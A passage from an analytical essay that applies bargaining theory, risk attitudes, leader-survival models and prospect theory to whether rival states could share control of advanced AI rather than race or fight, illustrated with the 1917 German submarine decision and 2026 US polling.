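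A guaranteed minimum makes the race less attractive to states that like risk, because it reduces the winner's share. Two states with r = 2 would prefer the limited race to an unrestrained one only if the minimum were no more than about 4 per cent of the prize, and to a fight only if it were no more than about 10 per cent. Such a small share would also do little to stop the loser from attacking. A tenth of the prize is worth 0.01 to a state with r = 2, which would still fight if its chance of winning were above 11 per cent. The same tenth is worth 0.32 to a state with r = 0.5, which would fight only if its chance were above about 42 per cent. The guarantee is therefore most useful with cautious states, which need a lottery least.

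If the winner of a race gained a decisive strategic advantage, the loser could not refuse the result, so the result would be easier to enforce than that of a coin toss. But the winner could then withhold the guaranteed minimum from the loser, and nobody would be strong enough to stop it.

The loser might also attack before the other side's lead became decisive. Powell's model of shifting power gives a rough idea of how large a lead would provoke this. Suppose that fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize and that one side's chance of winning a war is about to rise by Δ. A risk-neutral rival that cares enough about the future will attack at once if Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough, such as from 50 to just over 75 per cent. A decisive strategic advantage would raise the leader's chance to nearly 100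 per cent, so a race that stayed peaceful for years could become dangerous near the end.

Each side would also need to verify that the other was keeping to the limits. Besides counting chips, inspectors would need to find out what each side was training and whether it had passed the safety test, and to look for secret projects. The states would then have to agree on who had won. This would be harder than agreeing on the result of a coin toss, because AI development has no clear end point and a state might hide its lead or deny that it had fallen behind. After the race, the winner would need evidence that the loser had stopped competing, and the loser would need some assurance of receiving its share.

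### What a taste for risk can explain

A strong enough taste for risk can alone explain why two states reject every fixed division of the prize. It could also explain why they choose a race with rules over a treaty that shares control of AI. But it usually can't explain why they fight a war unless they also cannot trust each other to honour the result of a less destructive gamble.

The states' attitude to risk matters more than Powell's classification of such wars as commitment problems suggests. Two risk-neutral states of equal and stable strength could each accept half of the prize, even with no court to enforce the split, because neither would gain by attacking. Two risk-seeking states (r = 2) with such a court could toss a coin for the prize and would have no reason to fight. Without the court, war can become the best gamble available to them. No court can force a nuclear power to give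 up what it has lost in a lottery, so whether two nuclear rivals have a settlement they would both keep may depend on how much they like to gamble.

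## When winner-take-all stakes make sharing worth less than a gamble

A government might turn down half of the world's AI computing power because it expects the technology to be winner-take-all, with whoever is slightly ahead ending up with nearly all the control. It might also turn down half of the control itself if its preferences are winner-take-all, meaning that it values half of the control much less than half as much as full control. People who call the contest over AI winner-take-all often mean both, but only the preferences resemble the taste for risk in the x^r example. A winner-take-all technology can make the bargaining range very narrow, but it rarely eliminates it.

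### Claims about technology and claims about preferences

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a strong version of the technological claim, in which the first state to build superintelligence could forcibly stop every other AI programme and make its dominance permanent. *how to make the future better* suggests that a country with a temporary lead could outgrow its rivals without force, by seizing unowned resources in the solar system and gaining perhaps a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun.

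Advanced AI may be less winner-take-all than this. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that even a decisive lead may be temporary, and that nobody could monopolise advanced AI if spies stole it or several countries developed it at about the same time. In an essay written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz adds that a state can fail to impose its will on a much weaker one. The United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, keep the modern world away with stone-age technology. These examples are weaker evidence about a ruthless state, since the essay is about imposing one's values without doing unacceptable moral harm.

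Mateusz also separates the claim that AI could give a country a decisive strategic advantage from the claim that it would be good for the United States to have one. Someone could accept both and still prefer a settlement, because a state that wants the whole prize refuses half only if it values half less than a fight for the whole. Models of AI races often use a single number for the advantage of winning, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* does, so they don't show how much of that advantage comes from the technology and how much from what states want.

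### Why the metric of the stakes matters

O'Neill argues that it is meaningless to call a state risk-averse or risk-acceptant, in the usual economic sense, unless its goal has an interval scale, on which equal differences mean the same thing. Money has such a scale, because the difference between $2 and $3 is one dollar, as is the difference between $5 and $6. IQ scores do not, because it is unclear in what sense a rise from 60 to 70 equals a rise from 130 to 140. Without equal intervals, a gamble has no meaningful average outcome, so nobody can say whether a state prefers the average to the gamble. Most foreign policy decisions involve several goals, only some of which have such a scale.

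A goal may also have several good scales that give opposite answers about whether someone likes risk. O'Neill imagines someone who invests $10,000 for ten years and values an annual interest rate i at i^(3/2). This investor prefers an equal chance of 10 or 20 per cent a year to a certain 15 per cent, and so appears to like risk when outcomes are measured by interest rate. But after ten years the two rates turn $10,000 into about $25,900 and $61,900, which average about $43,900. The investor would rather have $43,900 for certain than take the gamble, and so appears to dislike risk when outcomes are measured in dollars.

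The investor's preferences are the same in both descriptions. A certain 15 per cent produces only about $40,500, so a guarantee of the average interest rate is a different offer from a guarantee of the average sum of money. (With this formula the two attitudes conflict only at rates above about 6 per cent.) Treating money as the real goal doesn't solve the problem, because the investor wants to spend it on a holiday, and the relation between money and days of holiday could make them look risk-acceptant again. The attitude to risk that an analyst finds therefore depends partly on the metric of the stakes, meaning the quantity in which the analyst measures each side's share.

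O'Neill accepts Fearon's use of territory, which is easy to measure, but asks how to apply Fearon's conclusions to disputes that have no such measure. Advanced AI raises this problem. Governments could count chips, but "half of the control" might mean full control of half of the systems, an equal vote on how to use all of them, or a veto. A state could value these very differently, so saying that it values half of the control at a quarter of the whole means little unless "half" is defined.

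The chance of gaining full control is easier to define, but an analyst can't learn a state's taste for risk from its attitude to that chance. Stefánsson and Bradley (2019) explain in *What Is Risk Aversion?* that, under standard expected utility theory, a lottery's value is proportional to the probability of its prize. A 40 per cent chance of control is therefore worth twice as much as a 20 per cent chance to every state that follows the theory, so all of them are risk-neutral by this measure. The same states can appear risk-seeking when the analyst measures outcomes by the number of chips they hold.

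O'Neill also offers a test of risk attitudes that needs no scale. Suppose you can choose between two gambles. The first gives you an even chance of winning both a sports car and a speedboat or winning neither. The second always gives you exactly one of them, with an even chance of each. Either way, you have a 50% chance of getting the car and a 50% chance of getting the boat. If you choose the first gamble, you are risk-acceptant. A government might similarly want both the strongest AI-equipped army and the power to write the world's rules for AI. It would choose the first gamble if it thought that each was of little use without the other.

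### How a steep technology narrows the range

Suppose that A has a share x of the computing power, B has the rest, and A's chance of gaining full control of advanced AI is

x³ / (x³ + (1 − x)³).

A then has an even chance of control with half of the computing power, a 77 per cent chance with 60 per cent of it, and a 93 per cent chance with 70 per cent. If the two states fight instead, the winner takes all the computing power and is certain to gain control. If each state is equally likely to win and loses 0.1 from the fighting itself, fighting is worth 0.4 to each.

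A will settle only if its share, x, gives it at least a 40 per cent chance of control. This requires (x/(1 − x))³ to be at least 0.4/0.6, so x must be at least about 0.47. B's share must also be at least about 0.47, so both will accept a division only if A's share is between about 0.47 and 0.53. If the chance of control were proportional to computing power, the range would be 0.40 to 0.60.

Both states care only about their chance of control, but an observer who looked only at their computing power would think that the weaker one sought risk and the stronger one avoided it. A state with a quarter of the computing power has less than a 4 per cent chance of control. It would much prefer an even chance of having half or nothing, which would raise its chance of control to 25 per cent. A state with three quarters has a 96 per cent chance of control, and would refuse to exchange its share for an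 even chance of having half or everything.

The range narrows but doesn't close, because the two sides' chances of control add up to 1 under every division. A fight is worth 0.4 to each side, or 0.8 in total, so some division always gives both sides more than they would get by fighting. A steeper technology only narrows the range of such divisions. If the exponent is 10 instead of 3, the acceptable divisions run from about 0.49 to 0.51. If the exponent is 3 but A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, they run from about 0.53 to 0.61.

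In the extreme case, a single extra chip would make its owner certain of control. Two equally strong states could then accept only an equal division. If A had a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, no division would satisfy both sides, because an equal one would give A too little and any other would give one side nothing. The extra chip would be an indivisible prize of the kind Fearon discusses. The states could draw lots for it with odds of 70 to 30, provided the loser kept its word.

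A steep technology may even help two risk-acceptant states settle. If r = 2 and the metric is each side's share of control, they would refuse to govern AI jointly on equal terms, because half the control is worth only 0.25 to each. But they might agree to divide the chips equally and let the technology determine who gains control. Each would then have an even chance of full control, which is worth 0.5, without fighting a war. Like the limited race, this is a peaceful lottery, and it works only if the state that is falling behind does not attack before the result is final.

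The agreement also depends on an accurate count of chips. If the two states agree to hold equal stocks but A secretly keeps an extra fifth, B's chance of control falls from 50 to about 37 per cent, which is less than it would get by fighting. If control were proportional to computing power, B would still have a 45 per cent chance and a reason to keep the agreement. When control depends more steeply on computing power, modest cheating, or even the suspicion of it, becomes a reason for war. Private information would cause such a war, since a division existed that both sides preferred to fighting.

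### When both sides lose by sharing

The bargaining range closes if every division is worth less to the two sides combined than a fight would be. If fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, this happens when the values they place on their shares always add up to less than 0.8. The technology in the last example can't cause this, because the chances add up to 1, but the states' preferences can.

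Suppose 30 per cent of the prize's value to each state comes from having no rival, and the other 70 per cent grows in proportion to its share. Half of the prize is then worth 0.35, and each state needs at least 57 per cent to prefer a settlement to a fight worth 0.4, so no division can satisfy both. No division will work whenever the value of having no rival exceeds the two sides' combined cost of fighting, which is 20 per cent of the prize here. This holds whatever the odds, as long as each side would expect some net gain from a fight. If fighting cost each side only 0.02, settlement would be impossible once having no rival accounted for more than 4 per cent of the prize's value.

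A government might want primacy for the prestige, but it might also fear what a rival could do with an equal share. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest that one actor with a decisive strategic advantage could, if necessary, stabilise a world in which states' failure to coordinate risked catastrophe. If two AI powers were likely to destroy each other and a single one would be safe, both might lose by sharing. Suppose that shared control had a 25 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe worth 0 to both sides. An equal share would then be worth 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, slightly less than the fight.

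A state that refuses half for this reason may still dislike gambling. Stefánsson and Bradley recount a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson about a professional gambler who owns a single copy of a favourite book. He refuses to exchange it for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst calls him risk-averse, but the gambler replies that he is used to risk and has no use for a second or third copy. Conversely, a state that wants sole control will gamble for the whole because half is of little use to it.

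Stefánsson and Bradley argue that this distinction matters because people often use decision theory to explain choices or recommend policies, and both uses require knowing what someone values. Economists commonly think it doesn't matter, since both motives can lead to the same choices. But for a negotiator, the motive affects which offers might work. A government that fears its rival's half might settle if inspections and limits on weapons made that half less dangerous. The same measures would do little to persuade a government that simply likes all-or-nothing bets.

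A wish to rank first causes a different difficulty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in 2014 that if several people each want to top the Forbes list of the rich, no amount of wealth can satisfy all of them. Sharing doesn't destroy first place, since a state with 51 per cent of the computing power still holds it, but only at its rival's expense. If second place is worth nothing and a tie is worth less than 0.4 to each side, no division will satisfy both. The two states might still settle if one cared more about military AI and the other about commerce, and each could lead in its own field.

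A government may also oppose its rival's vision of the future, but this alone doesn't eliminate the bargaining range. Suppose a state values its own system everywhere at 1 and its rival's system everywhere at −1. If the state is risk-neutral, it values half of the world under each system at 0, midway between victory and defeat. Its hostility does widen the gap between victory and defeat from 1 to 2. A war that lowers the state's payoff by 0.1 is then only a twentieth of what is in dispute, and the range shrinks from 0.40–0.60 to 0.45–0.55.

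The range closes only if at least one side thinks a divided world is worse than the midpoint between defeat and victory, by enough to outweigh the costs of fighting. Bostrom gives the example of an Afghan Taliban and a Swedish humanist, who might both be unhappy with a compromise that let girls attend school only until ninth grade, or one that educated Swedish girls but not Afghan ones. If two governments felt this strongly about their political systems, each might value an equally divided world at −0.5, which is a quarter of the way from defeat to victory. A fight would get them almost halfway on average.

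Different values can also make a deal easier. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes trade or compromise between people with partly different values as the most likely way to reach a mostly great future. A government that cared mainly about its own region and one that cared mainly about settling space could each get most of what it wanted. The values they placed on their shares would add up to more than 1, so the range of deals both would accept would be wider than Fearon's. Whether incompatible visions prevent a settlement therefore depends on whether each side could tolerate the other's system at a distance.

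### Why great wealth favours a settlement

If AI made its owners enormously rich, a small share might be enough for almost anything they wanted. Suppose that winning would give a state a million times its present resources, that the loser would keep what it has now, and that each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to the state. With W = 1,000,000, a share x of the prize is worth

log(1 + Wx) / log(1 + W).

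The whole prize amounts to six tenfold increases and half of it to about 5.7, so half is worth about 0.95 of the whole.

A fight worth 0.4 is equivalent to 2.4 tenfold increases, or about 250 times the state's present resources. The state would therefore settle for about 0.025 per cent of the prize. Even if fighting caused no loss, it would settle for 0.1 per cent. A state with a 90 per cent chance of winning would still settle for about 6 per cent if fighting caused a loss of 0.1. Two equally strong states with these preferences would both accept almost any division.

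Bostrom made a similar argument in 2014. If the observable universe is as empty as it looks, it contains more than one vacant galaxy for every person alive. Most people would much rather be sure of one galaxy's worth of resources than have a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. Self-interest should therefore generally favour a deal that guarantees everyone a share, even a tiny one. The argument assumes that people's wants can be satisfied, so that further resources are eventually worth little to them.

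Much smaller gains would satisfy many ordinary wants. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5 per cent of the world's output could pay everyone $40,000 a year if the world economy were 50 to 75 times its size in 2017. They think power probably has diminishing value too, because most people would rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives and otherwise none. This is less reassuring about governments, because people who seek high office presumably want power over others.

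*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* adds that trying to grab most of the new resources would provoke opposition and perhaps a destructive conflict, for gains worth little to someone who already had plenty. Greater wealth can also outweigh a moderate wish to have no rival. If having no rival accounts for 30 per cent of the prize's value and the rest follows the logarithmic formula, half of the prize is worth 0.66, well above the 0.4 from a fight. No division would work if having no rival accounted for more than about 58 per cent of the value. That threshold falls to 20 per cent when the rest of the value is proportional to the share.

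These calculations assume that each side will receive its share. According to Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, a deal between major powers to share resources after AGI would need much stronger ways to enforce international agreements. A satiable winner would have less to gain by cheating, since it could hand over half the prize and lose only a twentieth of its value. But even that small gain would be a reason to cheat if nobody could punish the winner for doing so.

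### Values that grow in proportion to resources

Some people have goals that even a large fortune could not fully satisfy. Bostrom noted that several ethical theories, especially those that add up everyone's welfare, value resources in direct proportion to their amount. A billion galaxies could support a billion times as many happy lives as one, so a utilitarian would value them a billion times as much. A government whose ideology called for as many people as possible to live under its system might think similarly.

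Selfish wants might also become harder to satisfy. A billionaire today doesn't live a thousand times longer than a millionaire, but if people could exist as digital minds, a thousand times as much money might buy a thousand times as much computing power and experienced life. Bostrom doubted that this would make selfish people risk-neutral. Physics limits how far extra resources can lengthen a single continuous life, and he expected most people to prefer 2,000 extra years for certain to a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, even though the gamble averages 3,000.

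Even if this reply succeeds, it shows only that states are risk-neutral, not risk-acceptant, so Fearon's bargaining range remains. For every possible division to fail, at least one government's utility would have to grow faster than its resources, perhaps because it had a project that required more than half of all resources. It is hard to think of many such projects other than ruling everyone.

Proportional values are still dangerous because they make the losses from war look small. Suppose the prize is again a million times what each state now owns, and each would lose the equivalent of everything it has today in a war. To a government with proportional values, that loss is a millionth of the prize. If two such governments had even odds of winning, they would both prefer a deal to war only if it gave each a share of the prize between 0.499999 and 0.500001. Almost any error in their estimates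 of each other's strength could prevent them from finding such a deal.

A settlement is much easier if only one of the two states has proportional values. With costs of 0.1 and even odds, the proportional state needs 40 per cent of the prize, while a rival with the logarithmic preferences above needs only 0.025 per cent. The logarithmic state could let the other have nine tenths of the prize and still get 100,000 times its present resources, which it values about 0.83 times as much as the whole prize. But if it also wanted to avoid being dominated by its rival, it would have to worry about what the rival might do with the other nine tenths.

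## Leaders who gamble because a poor settlement would cost them office

A settlement that is good for a country can still cost the leader who signs it their office. Leaders who expect to lose office over a poor result have little reason to prefer a narrow defeat to a crushing one, so they may take a gamble that doesn't benefit their country. In *Risky but Rational*, Goemans and Fey (2009) show how this can lead to war even if neither leader is risk-seeking and both have the same information.

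### How the need for support creates a taste for risk

Each country in the model has a leader and a selectorate, the group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy this might be the voters, and in an autocracy the generals and senior officials. Leaders care only about office, which is worth 1 to them if they keep it and 0 if they lose it. They keep it if more than half of the selectorate supports them. Members of the selectorate do care about the dispute, and in country A each one backs the leader with probability x, which is A's share of the prize.

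If there are n supporters and each decides independently, the leader's chance of survival is approximately

Φ(√n × (x − 0.5)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This produces an S-shaped curve. With 200 supporters, a leader who brings home 30 per cent of the prize is almost certain to fall. The chance of survival is 8 per cent with 40 per cent of the prize, 50 per cent with half of it and 92 per cent with 60 per cent of it, and further gains make little difference. Below one half the curve is convex, so each extra slice of the prize helps the leader more than the one before. Above one half it is concave.

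A leader who expects 40 per cent of the prize has an 8 per cent chance of staying in office. An even gamble between 20 and 60 per cent of the prize has the same average, but it raises the chance of staying in office to 46 per cent. A leader who expects 60 per cent of the prize has a 92 per cent chance of staying in office, and would refuse an even gamble between 40 and 80 per cent because it would lower that chance to 54 per cent. Both leaders are risk-neutral about office itself, and seek or avoid risk only in shares of the prize.

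Fearon thought that risk-acceptant leaders were rare. Goemans and Fey reply that he had in mind leaders who like risk whatever their situation, and that leaders who like it only when they are doing badly may be common. (Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice, also uses an S-shaped curve, but there the shape comes from how people feel about losses.)

The curve is probably less steep in reality. Good or bad news reaches many supporters at once, so they don't make up their minds independently. A leader with 40 per cent of the prize might therefore have a better than 8 per cent chance of staying in office. With a flatter curve, leaders would have less to gain from gambling.

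### A gamble with the same average

Both leaders in the model know the expected outcome of the dispute, x0, and either can take what Goemans and Fey call a rational gamble, which is any lottery over outcomes whose average is x0. Because the average is fixed, a leader can't choose the gamble merely to improve the expected outcome. Generals can create such a gamble by pulling the soldiers from one part of the front to attack in another, or by trying an untested weapon. A government behind in AI might do so by putting most of its computing power into one unproven method.

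The best gamble for a leader in trouble accepts a risk of total defeat in return for a chance at a share just large enough to make the leader fairly safe in office. For the leader who expects 40 per cent of the prize, the best gamble is a 65 per cent chance of getting 61 per cent of it and a 35 per cent chance of getting nothing. This raises the leader's chance of staying in office from 8 to 62 per cent.

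A's leader moves first and can make an offer or gamble. If A's leader makes an offer, B's leader can accept it, or reject it and gamble. If A's leader gambles, B's leader can add risk but cannot remove any.

If the expected outcome would keep B's leader in office, B's leader adds no risk and accepts nothing worse than that outcome. A's leader then gambles if the expected outcome would remove them from office. If B's leader instead expects to lose office, A's leader must decide whether to offer B's leader enough to settle. The table shows this choice when A expects to get 80 per cent of the prize, A's leader needs half the prize for an even chance of staying in office, and each leader has 200 supporters.

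| Share B's leader needs for an even chance of survival | Share A must offer to prevent a gamble | A's leader's chance of survival after a deal | A's leader's chance of survival if B gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 60% | 8% | 76% |
| 50% | 46% | 69% | 69% |
| 40% | 38% | 95% | 82% |

A's leader makes the offer if B's leader needs 40 per cent of the prize, and both probably stay in office. But A's leader would rather gamble than concede 67 per cent. The threshold is 50 per cent because A's leader also needs half. As with two states that have r = 2, a settlement fails when the two sides' needs add up to more than the whole prize.

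Goemans and Fey instead say that the losing leader gambles if the outcome matters more to that leader's supporters than to the winner's. But this conclusion depends on fixing the share that A's leader needs at one half. War requires that no division of the prize meets both leaders' needs, and unequal needs alone don't guarantee that. If A's leader needed only a quarter of the prize, A's leader could give B's leader 60 per cent and remain secure, even though the outcome would still matter more to B's supporters.

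The model treats fighting as harmless. Goemans and Fey argue that adding some harm would leave their result intact, since the leader who gambles strictly prefers gambling. That is true if the harm is modest. In Fearon's model, the harm done by war guarantees that a better deal exists, but a leader who cares only about office is affected by that harm only if supporters hold it against the leader. Such a leader may therefore give little weight to the deaths and destruction that a treaty would prevent.

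A peaceful lottery with the same odds as a war would give each leader the same chance of staying in office as the war would, provided that their supporters judged only the result. But supporters who would forgive a leader for losing territory in a war could be furious with one who lost it on a coin toss.

The supporters would do better if they could promise not to punish a leader who started from a weak position. Nothing would hold them to that promise after a bad result, so the leader has no reason to believe it. Goemans and Fey therefore call this a commitment problem between a leader and the selectorate, whereas Fearon and Powell write about promises between states.

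### Germany's submarine gamble

Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany's decision in January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare against neutral as well as enemy shipping. By the end of 1916, German leaders expected to lose a long war and feared that a disappointing peace would bring down the monarchy. The Socialists had become the largest party in parliament before the war, and the landowners, industrialists and officers who dominated the country were unwilling to share power with the working class. They hoped instead to reward the public with annexed land and make defeated enemies pay for the war, which would require something close to victory.

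British leaders were in a safer position. Their generals expected to win eventually, and the government could offer workers political reform in return for their sacrifices. During the war it prepared a law, passed in 1918, that more than doubled the electorate.

On 19 December 1916, the new prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded restitution, reparations and guarantees that would end the power of the Prussian military caste. British leaders knew that Germany would refuse. They still made no better offer, although they also knew about the danger from submarines and the Cabinet heard on 28 December that Germany would probably resume unrestricted attacks from March.

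Germany's leaders expected the campaign to bring the United States into the war. Their ambassador in Washington had warned them repeatedly, and on 8 January Field Marshal Hindenburg summed up a meeting of military chiefs by writing: "We count upon war with America and have taken all precautions." The navy promised to weaken Britain enough to force it to negotiate before American help could arrive. General Ludendorff doubted that U-boats could defeat Britain, but hoped that a shortage of shipping would make it ready for a "sensible peace".

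The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the submarine campaign as an all-or-nothing gamble with Germany's existence. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they asked what he expected by autumn if Germany didn't use its submarines. He gave way, the Emperor approved the campaign on 9 January, and by April the United States was at war with Germany.

Goemans and Fey consider two other explanations. Germany might have wanted to signal its resolve, but it had already started such campaigns in 1915 and 1916 and backed down both times, so Britain would have learned little from a third. Or Germany might have doubted that its enemies would keep a peace treaty. It should then have insisted on defensible borders, yet its new demands were mostly economic, and it was willing to restore Belgium on certain conditions despite the army's objections. They also reject the idea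 that America would have entered the war anyway, since President Wilson had just won re-election on a promise to stay out.

They make a good case that fear of revolution mattered, but they have weaker evidence that the campaign was a gamble that left Germany's average prospects unchanged. Ludendorff called it the only way left to win in a reasonable time. If he thought it improved Germany's prospects on average, he needed no taste for risk to choose it. Some colleagues disagreed, including the interior minister, Karl Helfferich, who had warned in August 1916 that he could see only catastrophe following from it.

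Britain may have refused for another reason. Lloyd George wanted guarantees because he blamed the war on Germany's military rulers, and a government that expects its enemy to attack again has reason to reject a generous peace even if its own leaders are secure in office. Goemans and Fey test whether Germany feared broken promises, but not whether Britain did. The decision was also to escalate a war already under way, so it is less direct evidence about why leaders start wars. Goemans and Fey acknowledge that one case, chosen for its importance, cannot replace a statistical test.

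The German case suggests that such leaders may gamble more than once. Germany tried to start a revolution in Russia and attacked at Verdun before it turned to the submarines. In 1918 it launched a series of costly offensives. Goemans and Fey see these as successive attempts to obtain a peace that Germany's rulers could survive.

### When voters can't judge the decision

An earlier explanation, in Downs and Rocke's *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994), starts from the fact that heads of government usually know much more about a foreign conflict than voters do. Voters can't tell whether a decision was sensible when the leader made it, so they have to judge it by how it turned out. Removing leaders whose wars fail discourages reckless interventions, but it also means that some leaders lose office after making the best possible decision in a difficult case.

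The threat of losing office can also prolong a losing war. Suppose a president knows that a war has only a 10 per cent chance of success. Ending it now means certain removal, while continuing offers a 10 per cent chance of staying in office. The president continues, although voters with the same information would want to end the war. Downs and Rocke call this gambling for resurrection.

More openness could discourage gambling in Downs and Rocke's model, because informed voters could reward a leader for cutting the country's losses. It would not help in Goemans and Fey's later model, where supporters already know everything relevant and still punish bad results. According to Goemans and Fey, Downs and Rocke also assume that some leaders are more adventurous than others and that voters can't observe this. In Goemans and Fey's model, even a leader who isn't adventurous will gamble.

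Downs and Rocke's account fits AI more naturally because of secrecy. Voters would know little about the state of a classified programme or the chance that sabotage would work. A president who had promised to win an AI race and privately learned that the country was losing might keep racing in the hope of a breakthrough, even if a settlement was available.

### The price of saving a rival's face

Goemans and Fey argue that even a stronger side that understood the danger might not offer the weaker leader a deal good enough to present at home as a success, because it would have to give up too much. In the top row of the table, B can expect only 20 per cent of the prize from the conflict, but its leader needs 60 per cent to refrain from gambling. A's leader would have to hand over three times what B could expect to win, and would then probably lose office too. They argue that peace in 1917 would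 have required Britain to offer Germany far better terms than Germany was likely to win on the battlefield.

Face-saving deals are still possible in the model, which predicts that A will concede enough when B's leader needs only 40 per cent. The model also measures everything by a single share, so whatever one leader gains, the other loses. Actual negotiators can look for concessions that impress one public and hardly bother the other. In an AI settlement, equal status in a new international institution might matter a lot to the weaker government's supporters while requiring the stronger government to give up very little computing power.

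Trager (2024), in *A Preference for War*, argues that the prospect of an unfair settlement can also make leaders seek risk, because public approval of them depends partly on whether people think the settlement is fair. Leaders also have less incentive to accept terms that seem imposed on them. A concern for fairness may restrain the stronger side too, since its leader gains less from pressing for a larger share. Two deals that divide the chips identically could therefore have different effects on a leader's chances of staying in office, depending on how the governments reached them.

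### Could an AI settlement cost a leader office?

Leaders would gamble on AI for this reason only if their hold on office depended on the AI contest, their country's current position looked like a defeat, and the rival's leader could not or would not offer enough to change that. No published research from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a leader in this position.

American polls mostly suggest that AI decides few votes, so a poor settlement on it may not cost a leader office. After the November 2026 midterm elections, a Republican pollster reported that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent (quoted in Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). In an October survey that let people name several important issues, 35 per cent chose AI and 85 per cent chose the economy (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S.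 Midterms*, 2026).

Voters who did care about AI were often angry about its growth. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, found that 61 per cent of voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centres nearby, while 8 per cent liked them. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. So an agreement that slowed AI development might even help a president politically.

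An agreement that seemed to let China win could be different. A Politico poll described in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) found that 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split over whether to reduce the risk by slowing down and perhaps falling behind. President Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritise keeping a lead. A president who depends more on the party's base than on the whole electorate may face a selectorate less forgiving of such an agreement.

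There is also little sign that the current position looks like a defeat. Seth (2026) reports in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* that over a third of Americans regarded China as the leader, but they wouldn't necessarily remove a president over it. Rendall and colleagues allow that China may not be racing at present, though an American belief in a race could push it into one. China's leaders don't face competitive elections, so the relevant evidence would be what senior party and military figures would tolerate, which American polls can't show.

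*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes American party leaders presenting AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Axios's reporting that President Biden's team planned its moves to keep China from winning on AI. A government can want to win for security reasons without its leader fearing the loss of office. But talk of national survival might create that fear later, because a president who has told voters that the country's survival depends on winning will find it harder to defend a settlement that neither side wins.

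Even a leader in that position might hesitate if the gamble could end in nuclear war or loss of control over AI. In the model, a crushing defeat is no worse for the leader than an ordinary loss of office. Goemans and Fey suggest relaxing this assumption, because leaders may suffer a much worse fate after a total defeat. The leader who expects 40 per cent of the prize could accept a 35 per cent risk of getting nothing, but not if total defeat is worse than ordinary dismissal by more than about one and a half times the value of office. The leader would then choose a smaller gamble or none at all.

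## When both sides see a compromise as a loss

A leader might reject a settlement because it feels like a loss, even if nobody at home would punish them for signing it. Half of the world's AI computing power would be a gain for a government that has a tenth of it, but a loss for one that has nearly all of it. If two rivals each regard the whole prize as theirs, both will see any division as a loss, and people often gamble to avoid a loss. Maresca (2025) argues in *Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining* that this can leave no deal acceptable to both sides, even if they agree on the odds and would keep their word.

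### How people weigh losses

Maresca's argument relies on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between gambles. In prospect theory, people value changes from a reference point, whereas in standard theory they value final outcomes, such as how much money they end up with. People treat the reference point as neutral, so anything worse counts as a loss. It is often what a person has now, but it can also be what they expected or hoped to have.

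Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 25 graduate students to choose repeatedly between gambles and certain sums of money. The typical student would risk losing $100 on a coin flip only if they could win about $202. Psychologists use the term loss aversion to mean that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, in this case about twice as much.

People also show diminishing sensitivity, meaning each extra dollar matters less the further they are from the reference point. The first $50 of a loss hurts more than the next $50, so a certain loss of $50 can seem worse than an even chance of losing $100 or nothing. With gains, diminishing sensitivity makes people cautious, because the first $50 pleases them more than the next $50.

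The last part of the theory is probability weighting. People act as if small probabilities were larger than they are, and moderate and high ones smaller. In their choices, the students treated a 50 per cent chance of a loss as if it were about 45 per cent.

Together, these habits led the students to seek risk when a loss was likely and avoid it when a loss was unlikely. The median student would pay only $42 to avoid an even chance of losing $100, where the average loss was $50, but would pay $8 to avoid a one in ten chance of losing $50, where the average loss was only $5.

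Tversky and Kahneman value a loss of size z at −λz^β. Here λ measures loss aversion, and β measures how quickly sensitivity diminishes. If β is 1, every dollar of a loss hurts equally, and a lower β gives the value curve more curvature and makes a person more willing to gamble over losses. A probability p of a loss receives the weight

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ),

which equals p if δ is 1 and departs further from it as δ falls. The median student had a β of 0.88, a λ of 2.25 and, for losses, a δ of 0.69.

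### Two sides that each claim everything

Maresca keeps Fearon's model of two sides, a divisible prize and a costly war, but gives the sides the preferences of prospect theory instead of standard ones. In the simpler version of the model, each side's reference point is owning the whole prize, so every settlement is a loss for both. Maresca compares this to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, in which some on each side feel entitled to all of the territory. Total defeat is worth −λ, and total victory is worth 0 before the costs of war.

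If q is a side's chance of losing a fight and c is its cost of fighting, the largest share of the prize that it will concede to avoid the fight is

(w(q) + c/λ)^(1/β).

A deal is possible only if the most that each side will concede adds up to at least the whole prize. With the students' median values, even odds and a cost of 0.1, each side will concede at most (0.454 + 0.1/2.25)^(1/0.88), or about 45 per cent. Each therefore insists on keeping about 55 per cent, so no division satisfies both. If one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it insists on about 83 per cent and the other side on about 20 per cent, which still adds up to more than the whole prize, though by less.

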